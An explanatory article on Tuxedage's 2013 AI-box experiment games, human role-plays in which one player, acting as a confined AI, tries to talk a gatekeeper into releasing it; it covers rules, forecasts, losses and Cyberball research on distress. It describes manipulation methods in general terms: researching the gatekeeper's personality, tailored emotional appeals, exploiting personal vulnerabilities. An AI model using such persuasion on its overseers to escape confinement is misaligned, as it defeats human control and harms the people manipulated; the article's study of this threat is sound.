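# Tuxedage's Two AI-Box Losses of September 2013 and the Reasons Given for Stopping

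## What is the AI-box game, and how had Tuxedage done before the two losses?

The AI-box game is a role-play between two people over text chat. The AI player takes the part of an artificial intelligence whose makers keep it in a sealed computer, and the gatekeeper takes the part of the person who can let it out. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, invented the game in 2002, and its players call it the AI Box Experiment. Some years later it gained a following on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where a user named Tuxedage took it up in 2013. On 27 September of that year, Tuxedage reported losing two games as the AI, about three weeks after announcing a win in the same role. Such wins were rare enough that strangers were offering hundreds of dollars for a game.

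### The question and the rules

The game grew out of an argument about AI safety, which Yudkowsky wrote as a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping a very capable AI on a machine whose only connection to the world is a text channel to its programmers, who would let it out once they were sure of it. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a much smarter one would persuade the person at the keyboard to release it. The first speaker cannot imagine any words that would work, since one can always say no. The second then proposes a bet in which they talk for two hours in a private chat channel, and the gatekeeper gets $10 if the AI is still in its box at the end.

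No superhuman AI existed in 2002, so a human had to play the part. If an ordinary person can persuade a determined gatekeeper to open the box, that is a counterexample to "I can always say no", and a far more capable mind should presumably do at least as well. But an ordinary person's failure doesn't show that a far more capable mind would fail too. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

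Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and against David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake. Both men let him out. The players agreed on only two rules for those games, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules afterwards, and his list became the standard rules.

Under the rules, the gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI player for a minimum time that the two agree on beforehand. Yudkowsky advised AI players to ask for at least two hours because typing is slow. The AI player may promise or threaten anything inside the story but may not use real-world bribes or threats. The only real money in the standard game is a sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.

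Release has to be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words in answer to another question does not count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or an internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, gives a short summary in which the AI player wins when the gatekeeper types "you are out" and the gatekeeper wins by lasting two hours without typing it.

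The time limit also protects the AI player. Unless the AI player concedes, the AI cannot lose before time is up, so a gatekeeper may not announce at the start that they will destroy the AI the first time it asks to be released. Play can continue past the agreed time for as long as the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking. The gatekeeper has great freedom in how to resist, and may argue logically or illogically, flatly refuse, or drop out of character.

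Finally, neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except who won, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them and still feel safe. The drawback is that outsiders learn that a gatekeeper gave in but not why.

### January 2013: a loss to Leotal

Tuxedage's first game was as the AI, against Leotal, a LessWrong user who also went by MixedNuts. Leotal kept the AI in. The game seems to have run far longer than the usual two hours, since a later opponent of Tuxedage's was amazed that Leotal had lasted six. Leotal had expected a battle of wits for bragging rights, but afterwards called the experience emotionally wrecking and did not want to be gatekeeper again soon. It was probably worse for Tuxedage, who swore off the game.

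In the write-up, posted on 21 January, Tuxedage said that losing had not made the problem feel harder and that winning as the AI was "actually ridiculously easy, and a lot easier than most people assume". That is a strange conclusion to draw from a defeat, and Tuxedage later accepted that it would look bad without a victory to support it.

### September 2013: one win in each role

The victory came about seven months later. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two new games, both against regulars of the LessWrong chat channel. Tuxedage won the first as the gatekeeper and the second as the AI, so only the second could support the January claim.

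Tuxedage's gatekeeper win was against Fjoelsvider, who thought an AI could escape easily and wanted to test the idea. They used the standard rules, and Tuxedage did not prepare. About halfway through, Tuxedage decided to do more than wait for time to run out and began persuading the AI to stay in the box voluntarily. This worked, and Fjoelsvider conceded, as the standard rules allow, after 1 hour 20 minutes and 7,066 words. If the game is evidence of how easy the AI role is, it is evidence against the January claim, because an AI player who expected to escape easily lost to an unprepared gatekeeper with time left.

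Tuxedage changed the rules for the second game. As Tuxedage read them, the standard rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook and chat with other people during the game. Tuxedage thought that typing "k" without reading was against the spirit of the game, and found that browsing and chatting broke the gatekeeper's immersion in the story. The Tuxedage rules therefore require the gatekeeper to read what the AI player writes, think about it and reply, and forbid doing anything else during play.

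There is a fair case for requiring the gatekeeper to reply. Yudkowsky had already ruled out turning away from the screen to listen to music for two hours, and nobody would build an AI to answer questions and then ignore the answers. But the requirement also helps the AI player. Tuxedage's plan depended on giving the opponent little time to think between arguments, and Tuxedage said the duty to reply had helped. Some readers objected that a test of confinement should not make the AI's job easier. A commenter in a later discussion, *ai box experiment are people still interested*, pointed out that only the gatekeeper has to stay engaged, so an AI player could answer at random intervals and bore the gatekeeper into giving up. Tuxedage did not win by stalling, but did win under rules that favored the AI player more than Yudkowsky's did.

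SoundLogic looked like a hard opponent, having played gatekeeper before and won every time, according to Tuxedage. SoundLogic wanted to play because they couldn't imagine what kind of argument could work and thought that gap was worth filling, which is almost word for word the position in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Based only on what they knew of Tuxedage, SoundLogic put the chance of an AI win at 1%. Stories about Tuxedage's earlier games raised that estimate to 10%.

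Payments went in the opposite direction from those in the standard game. SoundLogic paid $20 to play and owed another $40 if the AI got out, which created a financial reason not to give in. Tuxedage donated the proceeds to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI-safety charity that often received the stakes from these games, partly to answer the suspicion that the two had staged the result and that Tuxedage would secretly return the money.

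Tuxedage prepared for hours. This included learning what SoundLogic believed about ethics and AI, then listing 30 to 40 possible approaches, some logical and some emotional. Perhaps seven or eight of them would fit into the time. When asked how much of the preparation was tailored to SoundLogic, Tuxedage would say only "High".

During the game, Tuxedage was nervous, typed badly, and about halfway through dropped a promising approach for something improvised. SoundLogic said afterwards that more pressure at that moment might have ended the game. The AI got out anyway, before Tuxedage had used the approaches saved for last. Tuxedage was relieved not to need the harshest of these. When SoundLogic heard what it was, SoundLogic thought it would have worked and caused real anger. The two then talked about the game for nearly as long as they had played it, partly so that Tuxedage could make sure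 SoundLogic was all right.

Tuxedage did not publish the log (the full text of the conversation) of this win, but did let Leotal read it, and Leotal confirmed in a comment that the game had followed the rules. Leotal was a previous opponent and so only a "sorta independent" authority, in Tuxedage's phrase, but had no obvious reason to lie. SoundLogic's own testimony, that the game had been well worth $40 and that Tuxedage had been far more manipulative than expected, also supports the win. This is decent evidence that an experienced gatekeeper who wanted to win gave in, but it doesn't let an outsider judge whether the same approach would work on anyone else.

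Before the game, SoundLogic thought an oracle AI, which can only answer questions, had a 30% chance of persuading SoundLogic to let it out and a 70% chance of persuading an average person. Afterwards, SoundLogic raised both figures to 99% to 100% and gave Tuxedage a 90% chance of beating an average person. SoundLogic had just lost a draining game, so these estimates deserve some discount. When readers asked whether letting the AI out still seemed right, SoundLogic first wanted to wait a week or so, then, after some thought, said no. The state of mind behind the decision had lasted quite a while, though, and SoundLogic likened it to a phase that Tuxedage had induced.

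Tuxedage's win as the AI was unusual, but at least two other people had also won. Tuxedage believed Yudkowsky was the only other winner, and invited readers in the comments to prove otherwise. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* page lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who persuaded people to let him out many times. Corwin approached his subjects himself and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects came to him and had to listen for at least two hours.

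One win, after hours of research on a single opponent and with a rule change that helped, shows that a human AI player can succeed. It does not support the January claim that winning is "ridiculously easy," and Tuxedage's advice in the same announcement conflicts with that claim. Tuxedage told readers that gatekeepers should win by default, that any exception was a statistical anomaly, and that AI players were attempting something "impossible" and should not feel bad about losing.

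### The offers and the first price rise

Tuxedage did not want to play again and tried to deter challengers by charging $150 to play and another $150 if the AI got out. Challengers who felt uneasy about paying a person could give the money to MIRI instead. Tuxedage would not play friends at any price, believing that the game was too likely to damage a friendship and that a gatekeeper who knew the AI player was easier to beat.

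The price deterred fewer people than intended. A reader named Alexei, who could not see why saying no was so hard, agreed to pay the $150 fee and $150 for a win, and offered another $300 to a charity if the AI got out. Tuxedage found the sum very tempting but hesitated, knowing Alexei slightly. Somebody else promised a further $100 for a win if the full dialogue was published. Tuxedage refused to publish it, saying that another game would probably cost less than a log. Others wanted to play but could not afford it, including one who suggested a stake of about $5. One commenter remarked that there were plenty of would-be gatekeepers and hardly any AI players.

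Tuxedage then edited the announcement, saying the amounts on offer were astonishing, and raised the price. The fee doubled to $300 and the payment for a win tripled to $450, so a gatekeeper would owe $300 for holding out and $750 for giving in.

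## What happened in the two games that Tuxedage lost?

Tuxedage had beaten SoundLogic once, but one win could not show whether Tuxedage was good at playing the AI or had been lucky. In *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)*, Tuxedage gave this doubt as the reason for accepting a few more games despite disliking the role. Tuxedage expected to win both games, so two losses would be hard to dismiss, even though two games are a small test.

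Far more people wanted to play than Tuxedage wanted to face, so Tuxedage again took the highest bidders. Two people agreed to the raised price of $300, or $750 if the AI got out. The money was to go to MIRI.

A price like that deters some gatekeepers, but it deters confident ones less because they expect to pay less. Someone who thinks the AI has a 2% chance of getting out expects to pay about $309, which is the fee plus 2% of the extra $450. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% expects to pay $705. Tuxedage was therefore likely to face opponents who felt sure of winning. It is less clear whether such people are harder to beat. In the comments on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again and won*, one reader warned Alexei that failing to understand how gatekeepers lose might be a very good predictor of losing.

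### Alexei and the changed rule

Alexei had opened that exchange by calling the experiment "weak sauce" and asking for an AI player who had played at least one game, to avoid wasting time on an easy win. Alexei later admitted that this was rash and rested partly on a mistaken belief that many AI players had won. But Alexei was also curious whether people who opened the box did so because persuasion was stronger than Alexei had thought or because their defenses were weaker.

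Tuxedage was reluctant to play an acquaintance but agreed because of the stakes and because Alexei seemed likely to make an interesting gatekeeper. They set a date a week and a half ahead. Alexei spent the time studying the rules and found that having money at risk made the question of how an AI might win feel much more serious.

This study raised a worry about who decides the facts of the story, which under the standard rules is mostly the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and within the game the cure exists. The gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients, because the AI player also reports the results of every test. The AI player may even say how the AI's makers built it. Yudkowsky justified this by assuming an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts from anyone inspecting them.

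Alexei feared that an AI player could use this power to win instantly by announcing, for example, a mathematical algorithm that compels the gatekeeper to open the box. Timwi's *About the AI Box Experiment* had made much the same complaint in 2011, arguing that the cancer-cure rule let the AI win within seconds. The standard rules offer some protection, since release must be voluntary and the gatekeeper has the final say in disputes about the rules.

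Alexei's other fear is harder to answer. Alexei cared how the AI had been built, so an AI player could write a backstory in which the AI's makers had taken impossibly great care over safety, and Alexei might then feel compelled to let the AI out without being tricked. A gatekeeper is always free to reply, "I don't care how you were built."

The two players discussed many fixes. One was to suppose that the gatekeeper had found the AI on a computer in the desert, so that no competent organization could vouch for it. The standard rules allow such unusual settings if the players discuss them in advance. But the additions grew into what Tuxedage called "a monstrous web of rules", so to keep the game simple, Tuxedage accepted one sweeping change instead. The gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, would decide what was true in the fictional world. Otherwise they played by the Tuxedage rules.

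Tuxedage's own example shows how much the changed rule helped the gatekeeper. An AI player can argue that about 150,000 people die every day, 12,500 of them during a two-hour conversation, and that a released AI could save them. Under the standard rules, a gatekeeper can doubt the AI's intentions or insist that releasing it is more dangerous, but the deaths remain part of the scenario and the AI player can keep bringing them up. Under the changed rule, Alexei could end the argument by replying that nobody dies in this world. Alexei could also declare that the AI's makers had ignored safety, which would make the AI almost certainly hostile and its promises worthless.

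Nearly every reasoned case for opening the box depends on a claim about the world, such as what the AI can do or what will happen if it stays where it is. The change let Alexei hear the argument first and then delete the claim it depended on. This is worse for the AI player than a grim backstory agreed in advance, which the player can plan around. Tuxedage was especially exposed because he relied on a prepared script. He was left with appeals that did not depend on the facts of the story, including appeals to the gatekeeper's feelings.

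The changed rule is also a poor model of real confinement, because a guard can't stop people dying by saying so. Alexei had a point, though, since a real AI can't make itself safe by saying so either. The players could have agreed on a narrower rule, such as allowing the AI only the powers and history that both found plausible.

### Why Tuxedage thought the game against Alexei was lost

The game lasted exactly 2 hours 30 minutes, ran to about 13,000 words, and ended with the AI still in the box. Alexei had expected an easy win but reported coming close to losing a couple of times. Alexei called the game "a mind-trip" and said that Tuxedage had used strategies Alexei had never considered, even after reading extensively about the game. Neither player reported how often Alexei used the power to rewrite the world.

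Tuxedage had put more time and effort into this game than into any before it, and believed the play was better than in the previous two. Tuxedage called misreading Alexei's personality the "first and greatest mistake". Tuxedage knew that Alexei was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. Alexei also had strong feelings about making AI friendly and seemed unable to compartmentalize ideas. Tuxedage therefore expected an easy victory and chose methods based on these traits. These methods worked less well than expected, and Alexei proved to be a very strong gatekeeper.

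The loss to Alexei counts against Tuxedage's earlier view that friends are easier to beat. Knowing Alexei gave Tuxedage false confidence, and Alexei was more familiar with Tuxedage's methods than a stranger would have been.

Alexei also had to leave as soon as the agreed time ran out, when Tuxedage still had tactics left to try. Tuxedage suspected that Alexei would have stayed if possible, and that the extra time could plausibly have brought a win. Tuxedage concluded that future gatekeepers should have at least four hours free, even for a two-hour game. The shortage of time deserves less weight than the other explanations, because Leotal had held out for six hours in January and Tuxedage's next opponent held out for five.

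Tuxedage later called the rule change a mistake and attributed it to overconfidence after the SoundLogic win, a wish for a challenge, and a belief that the rules Alexei feared didn't matter much. But Tuxedage refused to use it as an excuse. Tuxedage had expected the change to lower the odds of winning only marginally, and reasoned that the defeat showed Tuxedage's own mistake in estimating them.

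This is a fair-minded response to losing, though possibly too harsh. Alexei came to believe that the AI would have won under the original rules. Tuxedage did not keep entirely to the refusal either, and wondered at the end of the same report whether "poor circumstances and handicaps" had caused both defeats. The changed rule probably did matter, but Tuxedage still misjudged something in agreeing to it and then predicting a comfortable win.

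### The anonymous gatekeeper

The other game had no such handicap. Tuxedage's second opponent, who stayed anonymous for personal reasons, paid the same stakes and played under the unmodified Tuxedage rules, which Tuxedage had earlier described as "marginally more advantageous to the AI" because they remove the worst things a gatekeeper can do. Tuxedage lost again, after 5 hours and 17,000 words.

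Because the opponent was anonymous, readers might reasonably doubt that the game took place, so Tuxedage let Alexei read the log. Alexei confirmed that the game had happened and that both players had followed the rules and the spirit of the experiment. Like Leotal, the witness for the SoundLogic game, Alexei was a former opponent whom Tuxedage had picked, but few people would fake a game they lost.

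The anonymous gatekeeper expected the game to be trivial for anyone who didn't take it very seriously. They planned to steer the conversation toward subjects they already knew they would not take seriously, and to keep Tuxedage there. This worked, at least partly, for a long time. The plan closely resembles the advice to gatekeepers that Tuxedage had published a few weeks earlier, which was to ask questions, direct the argument and give half-hearted replies to anything difficult.

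Tuxedage's account of the SoundLogic game revealed that Tuxedage relied on a script and designed its separate approaches to reinforce one another. Tuxedage withheld the specific arguments, but a gatekeeper who knows the general method can still look for weaknesses in it, and a script is no use once the conversation stops following it.

The anonymous gatekeeper used this knowledge and added deception. Neither player has said what the deception consisted of, but Tuxedage said that it drew out the wrong methods of attack and made much of the prepared material unusable. An AI player who chooses arguments to fit the gatekeeper's character has to read that character correctly, so a gatekeeper who gives false signals can lead the AI player to choose the wrong arguments. Tuxedage had also misread Alexei, though Alexei had not intended it.

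The rules don't forbid it, and they free the AI player too from the usual ethics of argument. Tuxedage hadn't expected it, having assumed that preparation was the AI player's job and that gatekeepers cared more about an interesting experience than about winning. The assumption is a little odd, since Tuxedage, as gatekeeper, had recently talked Fjoelsvider's AI into staying in its box.

Tuxedage's account places the discovery of the trick halfway through the game in one sentence and close to the end in another. Tuxedage then dropped the failing approach and tried to keep the game going by baiting the opponent with statements that they would not be able to walk away from. This may be why the game lasted twice as long as the one against Alexei. Tuxedage thought the recovery came too late because the approaches depended on one another and on unbroken immersion, so each new attempt was weaker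 than it would have been in its proper place.

The pace of the games fits this story. Tuxedage and Alexei exchanged about 87 words a minute, and Tuxedage and Fjoelsvider about 88. The anonymous game lasted five hours and averaged about 57, two-thirds of the usual pace, though one of its players compared the method to "logical speed chess". This is only a hint, because long pauses or slow typing would produce the same figure.

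The gatekeeper came close to losing. Tuxedage used what the gatekeeper called "a very major and creative exploit", which made it impossible to stay detached. The exploit broke no rules and involved no real-world threat. After that, the gatekeeper had to think about the arguments and saw a significant possibility of letting the AI out. They worked out what was happening just before it was too late, and said there was a large chance they would have given in if Tuxedage's earlier posts had been less detailed.

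The winner and the loser both attribute the result to the hints Tuxedage had published. Tuxedage was upset that the hints had led to the loss but did not regret publishing them. Tuxedage had played the AI against four gatekeepers, including Leotal, and called this one the hardest. The explanation is more convincing than the one about Alexei's early departure because both sides give it and it involves a specific advantage that earlier gatekeepers did not have to the same degree. It also means that the approach that beat SoundLogic worked partly because SoundLogic did not know what to expect.

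### The forecasts

Before each game, both players estimated the chance that Tuxedage would win. Afterwards each gatekeeper estimated how Tuxedage would do against an average person.

| Gatekeeper | Tuxedage's forecast of an AI win | Gatekeeper's forecast of an AI win | Result | Gatekeeper's later estimate of Tuxedage's chance against an average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei | 90% | 2% | AI stayed in | 80% |
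| Anonymous | 85% | Under 1% | AI stayed in | 90% |

Tuxedage's forecasts implied a 10% chance of losing to Alexei and a 15% chance of losing to the anonymous gatekeeper. If the games were independent, the chance of losing both was 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. The gatekeepers' forecasts implied a chance of just over 97%. Taken at face value, the gatekeepers' forecasts made the two losses about 65 times as likely as Tuxedage's did.

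The comparison is a bit unfair to Tuxedage, because both players gave their forecasts for the Alexei game before they changed the rules. Even if the change made that game an even contest, a much bigger effect than Tuxedage expected, the chance of losing both games would have been 0.50 × 0.15, or 7.5%, which is still low. It is also doubtful that the forecasts were independent, because the same person made both after the same encouraging win. If that win inflated Tuxedage's confidence, both forecasts were too high, a double defeat was always more likely than 1.5%, and the result reflects mistaken forecasts more than bad luck. Tuxedage did blame the last victory for overconfidence about the Alexei game.

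Both gatekeepers had predicted the results correctly, but afterwards thought their predictions had been bad ones. Alexei had felt sure of winning because he couldn't think of a persuasive argument, and later called that "a terrible method" of estimating how likely one is to be persuaded. He also decided that the SoundLogic win was due to skill, not luck, and that Tuxedage had in a sense won by defeating his original overconfidence. The anonymous gatekeeper had paid to prove that the game was trivial to win, and said that playing had completely refuted this. This gatekeeper now thought that the mental skills needed to hold out had little to do with most forms of intelligence, and that people who play to prove that fiction can't outsmart them are preparing for the wrong kind of challenge. Both gatekeepers said the game had been worth the money.

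These are generous verdicts from two people who had just won, and how much a near-loss should count is a separate question. The estimates of 80% and 90% against an average person are close to the 90% that SoundLogic gave after losing, but no average person had played.

Alexei's doubts had only ever been about human players. Before the game, Alexei already thought an oracle AI would have a 99% chance of winning if the two played a similar experiment, and afterwards raised this to more than 99.9%. The anonymous gatekeeper had thought an oracle AI would have a 50% chance of beating them and an 80% chance of beating an average person, and raised these figures to more than 80% and more than 99% after the game. They still guessed that human-level AI had only a 5% to 10% chance of arriving this century.

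## Why did Tuxedage want to stop, and did the decision hold?

Tuxedage's reasons for stopping, given on 27 September, are scattered through the report of the two losses, and some are more convincing than others. The most vivid is how bad losing felt. After the game against Alexei, Tuxedage felt horrible and spent days in what the report calls "catharsis", though that word normally means relief. Tuxedage offered two explanations. The first was that people feel worse about failing the harder they have tried, and no earlier game had taken as much work. The second was that trying to damage Alexei's psyche had left Tuxedage open to damage too.

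The first explanation is plausible and would apply equally to an exam or a chess tournament. But Tuxedage did not say how much work went into the game against the anonymous gatekeeper, and losing that one was also "incredibly difficult". The evidence linking effort to distress is therefore one game and a general belief about failure.

Tuxedage's moral discomfort was a separate complaint, and it began during preparation. Tuxedage cares about ethics and found it hard to search for whatever would work on a person without asking whether it was right. Tuxedage said that doing so "trained me to think in very unpleasant ways". The worry seems to be that someone who practices looking for people's weak points may get better at it and find it harder to stop. Tuxedage gave no example of this habit showing up outside the game.

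Some of the tactics that came out of this planning disgusted Tuxedage, even though the rules allowed them. That disgust is the only reason Tuxedage explicitly gave for hesitating to play again. Outsiders can't judge the tactics without the logs, but SoundLogic's reaction to the one Tuxedage held back in their game suggests that the disgust was more than squeamishness.

Tuxedage also expected to lose more often in future games. The anonymous gatekeeper had used the published hints to guess the tactics in advance, and Tuxedage thought that any sufficiently intelligent gatekeeper could now do the same, or at least recognize a tactic when they saw it. This forecast relied heavily on one unusually well-prepared opponent. A new approach might have surprised gatekeepers again, but it would have required more of the planning that Tuxedage found so unpleasant.

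The last reason was that the game had nothing interesting left to offer. Tuxedage attached this reason directly to the statement "I don't plan on playing again", but it is the least convincing one. Tuxedage had accepted the two games to find out whether the SoundLogic win was skill or luck, and still didn't know at the end. In the same answer, Tuxedage admitted to not understanding "why I keep getting drawn back to it", which suggests that the game was still interesting.

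### The cost of playing, even in a win

Tuxedage had complained about the AI role before either of these losses. When announcing the SoundLogic win, Tuxedage described playing the AI as draining and unpleasant, and reported being nervous during the game despite expecting to win. Tuxedage had hesitated to accept that game partly because of a hatred of losing, but also because the tactics were unethical and the role was exhausting, two objections that applied whatever the result.

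Much of the case for stopping would have stood even if Tuxedage had won both of the later games. Winning would have prevented days of misery, but not the exhaustion or the hours spent planning to manipulate someone. The trouble also seems specific to playing the AI, because Tuxedage found playing gatekeeper much less stressful. Tuxedage still enjoyed the role, calling the SoundLogic game "incredibly fun and enlightening" while saying in the same sentence that there should not be another.

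### Yudkowsky's two losses

Yudkowsky had already gone through something very similar. After his first two wins, people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to open the box. He thought they were mostly curious and not sincerely convinced that a superhuman AI would fail, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He said he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose, and that the experience had wrecked him for that day and the next.

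The gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out in the first of those three games later explained the other two. Interested in Yudkowsky's methods, this gatekeeper had tried to be indifferent to the stakes, and thought the win had made Yudkowsky overconfident. Yudkowsky then accepted challengers who had a real reason to hold out. In the gatekeeper's opinion, Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a meaningful outside motive to win, such as money or status.

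That is one player's opinion, based on very few games, but Tuxedage's story follows much the same pattern. Tuxedage won for a small sum, became overconfident, accepted richer challengers and lost to both. SoundLogic gave in despite having money at stake, but $40 is a weak motive compared with the extra $450 that Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper stood to lose.

Yudkowsky and Tuxedage gave overlapping reasons for stopping. Yudkowsky wrote about what losing did to him, while Tuxedage objected to the preparation as well. A commenter on Tuxedage's announcement of the SoundLogic win recalled that Yudkowsky also did not want to practice thinking like that. If the commenter remembered correctly, two of the very few people who had won as the AI disliked the role for the same reason.

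### Can a text chat cause real distress?

Many readers found this hard to believe. One commenter on the SoundLogic win, who claimed to be emotionally normal and fairly empathetic, couldn't understand how words in a chat window could take a toll on anyone when both players knew the story was fictional. The commenter accepted that graphic descriptions might disgust a reader and that an email about a real tragedy might cause distress, but said the game involved neither.

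A commenter on the two losses also found it hard to see where such strong feelings came from, since the players had agreed to take part, the rules banned real-world blackmail, and nobody had suggested that either player was unwell. The commenter leaned toward thinking that the whole thing was fabricated, but insisted that this showed how bewildered they were and was not an accusation. The discussion also included a comparison with sad films. People don't usually worry about the ethics of showing somebody a devastating film, which made it puzzling that Tuxedage was so apprehensive about a conversation.

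These are reasonable doubts for people who could not read a log. Someone who knew Tuxedage from the chat channel put the odds against fabrication at 100,000 to 1 or more, and another reader rightly asked whether anyone could be that sure even about a close friend. The log checks by Leotal and Alexei are better evidence, but they could only confirm what happened in the games. Readers had to take the players' word for how they felt the next day, since a log doesn't show that.

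Leotal won as gatekeeper and still reported finding the game emotionally wrecking. Tuxedage had exploited a vulnerability that Leotal knew about but had never expected to matter in this game, so had not prepared to defend. This suggests an answer to the sceptics, which is that the AI player can aim even a fictional story at something real in the gatekeeper's life. One reply to the baffled commenter similarly said that strong AI players look for personal information about their opponents and use it against them.

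Other readers offered everyday comparisons. One wrote that some people find email draining, and another suggested that being pushed to think about one's own death could be too. A third had recently nearly had a panic attack after reading a piece of fiction. A second sceptic found most of these examples unconvincing.

People differ in how much the game affects them. Alexei enjoyed it very much, despite nearly losing. Leotal's reluctance didn't last either. Commenting as MixedNuts on Tuxedage's September announcement, Leotal reported a second win as gatekeeper and was "Hungry for more".

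One commenter answered the sceptics with a psychology experiment recounted by a professor. In it, a volunteer plays virtual catch with two strangers who gradually stop throwing the ball to the volunteer. The players never communicate and know nothing about one another, yet the commenter said the experiment upset people so much that ethics boards will no longer approve it. The commenter also argued that films and novels are a poor comparison because their events happen to somebody else, whereas an AI-box player is part of the story.

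The experiment exists, and psychologists call it Cyberball. In the usual version, a computer program controls the other players, whom the volunteer believes to be human. But the claim about ethics boards is wrong. An ethics committee at the University of Düsseldorf had approved a Cyberball study published in April 2013, *Effects of Pre-Experience of Social Exclusion on Hypothalamus-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis and Catecholaminergic Responsiveness*. A committee at Kyoto University approved another, *The Relationship between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Interaction with Ostracized Others' Retaliation*, published that October, within weeks of Tuxedage's report.

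Ethics boards have continued to approve the experiment since then. Sohn, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth*, had permission from a University of Calgary board to run Cyberball with 40 people aged 16 to 24 who had each attempted suicide at least twice. They excluded anyone with current suicidal intent or an attempt in the past month, and required a parent or guardian to supervise each participant for at least 24 hours afterwards. The commenter's professor may have been thinking of one cautious board.

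The commenter was right that being left out of the game upsets people. Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found a large average effect of exclusion, at more than 1.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores normally vary.)

The sceptics' main point, though, was that players know the game isn't real. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) came close to testing whether this knowledge helps. It had 177 students across two experiments play a ball game for about four minutes. Excluded students received the ball twice at the start and then never again. Before measuring their mood, the researchers told some students the truth and had each of them confirm that no real person had excluded them. The excluded students still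 felt worse than the included ones, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the explanation made no clear difference.

In the second experiment, 52 of the 92 students also answered questions typically about 11 hours after leaving the laboratory. Students who had been excluded in the game were still more preoccupied with it and felt worse about it than the other students. Miketta and Friese also cite earlier research suggesting that exclusion may hurt just as much when players know in advance that they are playing with a computer. So a game can still harm players who know it is artificial.

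The distress in these experiments was mild, however. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative mood among excluded students who had been told the truth averaged 1.43 in the first experiment and 1.66 in the second, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 among included students. An AI-box game lasts for hours and may target a person's particular weaknesses, so it could well have a stronger effect, but the Cyberball experiments didn't measure how strong.

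Cyberball also does little to explain Tuxedage's distress, because Tuxedage was applying the pressure rather than receiving it. Much of that distress needs no special explanation, since Tuxedage had prepared hard, expected to win and then lost in front of an interested audience, which would upset many people in any contest.

### The vow and the price

Tuxedage had already tried simply promising to stop. After losing to Leotal in January, Tuxedage experienced what they later called "incredibly frustrating weird mental states" and vowed never to play again. Within eight months, Tuxedage had played two more games. Tuxedage admitted when announcing them to being terrible at predicting such restraint, but said in defense that the first game had been in the easier gatekeeper role and that money had been a better motivator than expected.

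SoundLogic's $60, which went to charity, was probably not enough by itself to overcome Tuxedage's strong dislike of the role. Tuxedage also wanted a win to back up the January claim, and had spent a long time after the defeat thinking about what might have worked.

In September, Tuxedage "technically" planned not to play again but made no new vow. Anyone who insisted could have a game for $3,000, plus another $3,000 if the AI got out. As before, the money could go to MIRI. Tuxedage hoped the sum was ridiculous and nobody would agree to it. A gatekeeper who gave in would owe $6,000, eight times what Alexei or the anonymous gatekeeper would have owed. Yudkowsky later left a similar opening, writing that only "sufficiently huge stakes" could make him play again.

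Setting a high price is a weak way to stop doing something, because it leaves the decision to anyone with enough money and curiosity. Tuxedage had just seen two people accept a price meant to put them off. The new price deterred some readers. One wondered how long it would take to save $3,000 and whether the game would be worth it. Another wanted the experience and was almost certain of losing, but would not pay that much. A third commenter pointed out that people who already gave a lot to MIRI could use money they had meant to donate anyway, and in effect play for free.

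The decision did not hold. By 30 December 2013, about three months later, Tuxedage had won another game as the AI against a gatekeeper who wished to remain anonymous. Tuxedage's note about the win gives no price, so it is unclear whether the gatekeeper paid the $3,000 or Tuxedage waived it. If the gatekeeper paid, Tuxedage kept to the stated terms but had hoped nobody would accept them.

Playing again counts against Tuxedage's prediction about the odds, because at least one gatekeeper gave in after Tuxedage had published the hints. It doesn't show that Tuxedage had invented or exaggerated the distress, since people often return to things that make them miserable.

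## How did the losses change the record, and what can the record show?

The two losses changed Tuxedage's overall record from two wins in three games to two wins in five. One of those wins came as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage's record as the AI went from one win in two games to one in four. In the report of the losses, Tuxedage admitted having hoped to "claim prowess at this game like Eliezer does" and said this was no longer an option.

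### The tally

| Reported in 2013 | Tuxedage's role | Opponent | What the gatekeeper paid | Result for Tuxedage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | AI | Leotal | Nothing reported | Loss |
| By 5 September | Gatekeeper | Fjoelsvider | Nothing reported | Win |
| By 5 September | AI | SoundLogic | $20, plus $40 for letting the AI out | Win |
| 27 September | AI | Alexei | $300, or $750 for letting the AI out | Loss |
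| 27 September | AI | Anonymous | $300, or $750 for letting the AI out | Loss |
| By 30 December | AI | Anonymous | Not stated | Win |
| Date unclear | AI | DEA7TH | Not stated | Win, if the player was Tuxedage |

SoundLogic believed that Leotal had lasted six hours, but Tuxedage's January post gives five hours and about 14,000 words. That is roughly 47 words a minute, even slower than the September game against the anonymous gatekeeper. That September game's slow pace is therefore weaker evidence that the gatekeeper was deceptive than it seemed when compared with the two faster games.

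The last two rows of the table are difficult because Tuxedage's notes seem to differ on the number of later wins. In a note later added to the report of the losses, Tuxedage announced a win in "a second game" against a gatekeeper who wished to remain anonymous and gave the record as three wins and three losses. In a note of 30 December on the January post, Tuxedage gave the same record but claimed to have "won two more" games. If there was only one further win, the record is 3–3 across both roles and 2–3 as the AI. If there were two, it is 3–3 as the AI and 4–3 across both roles.

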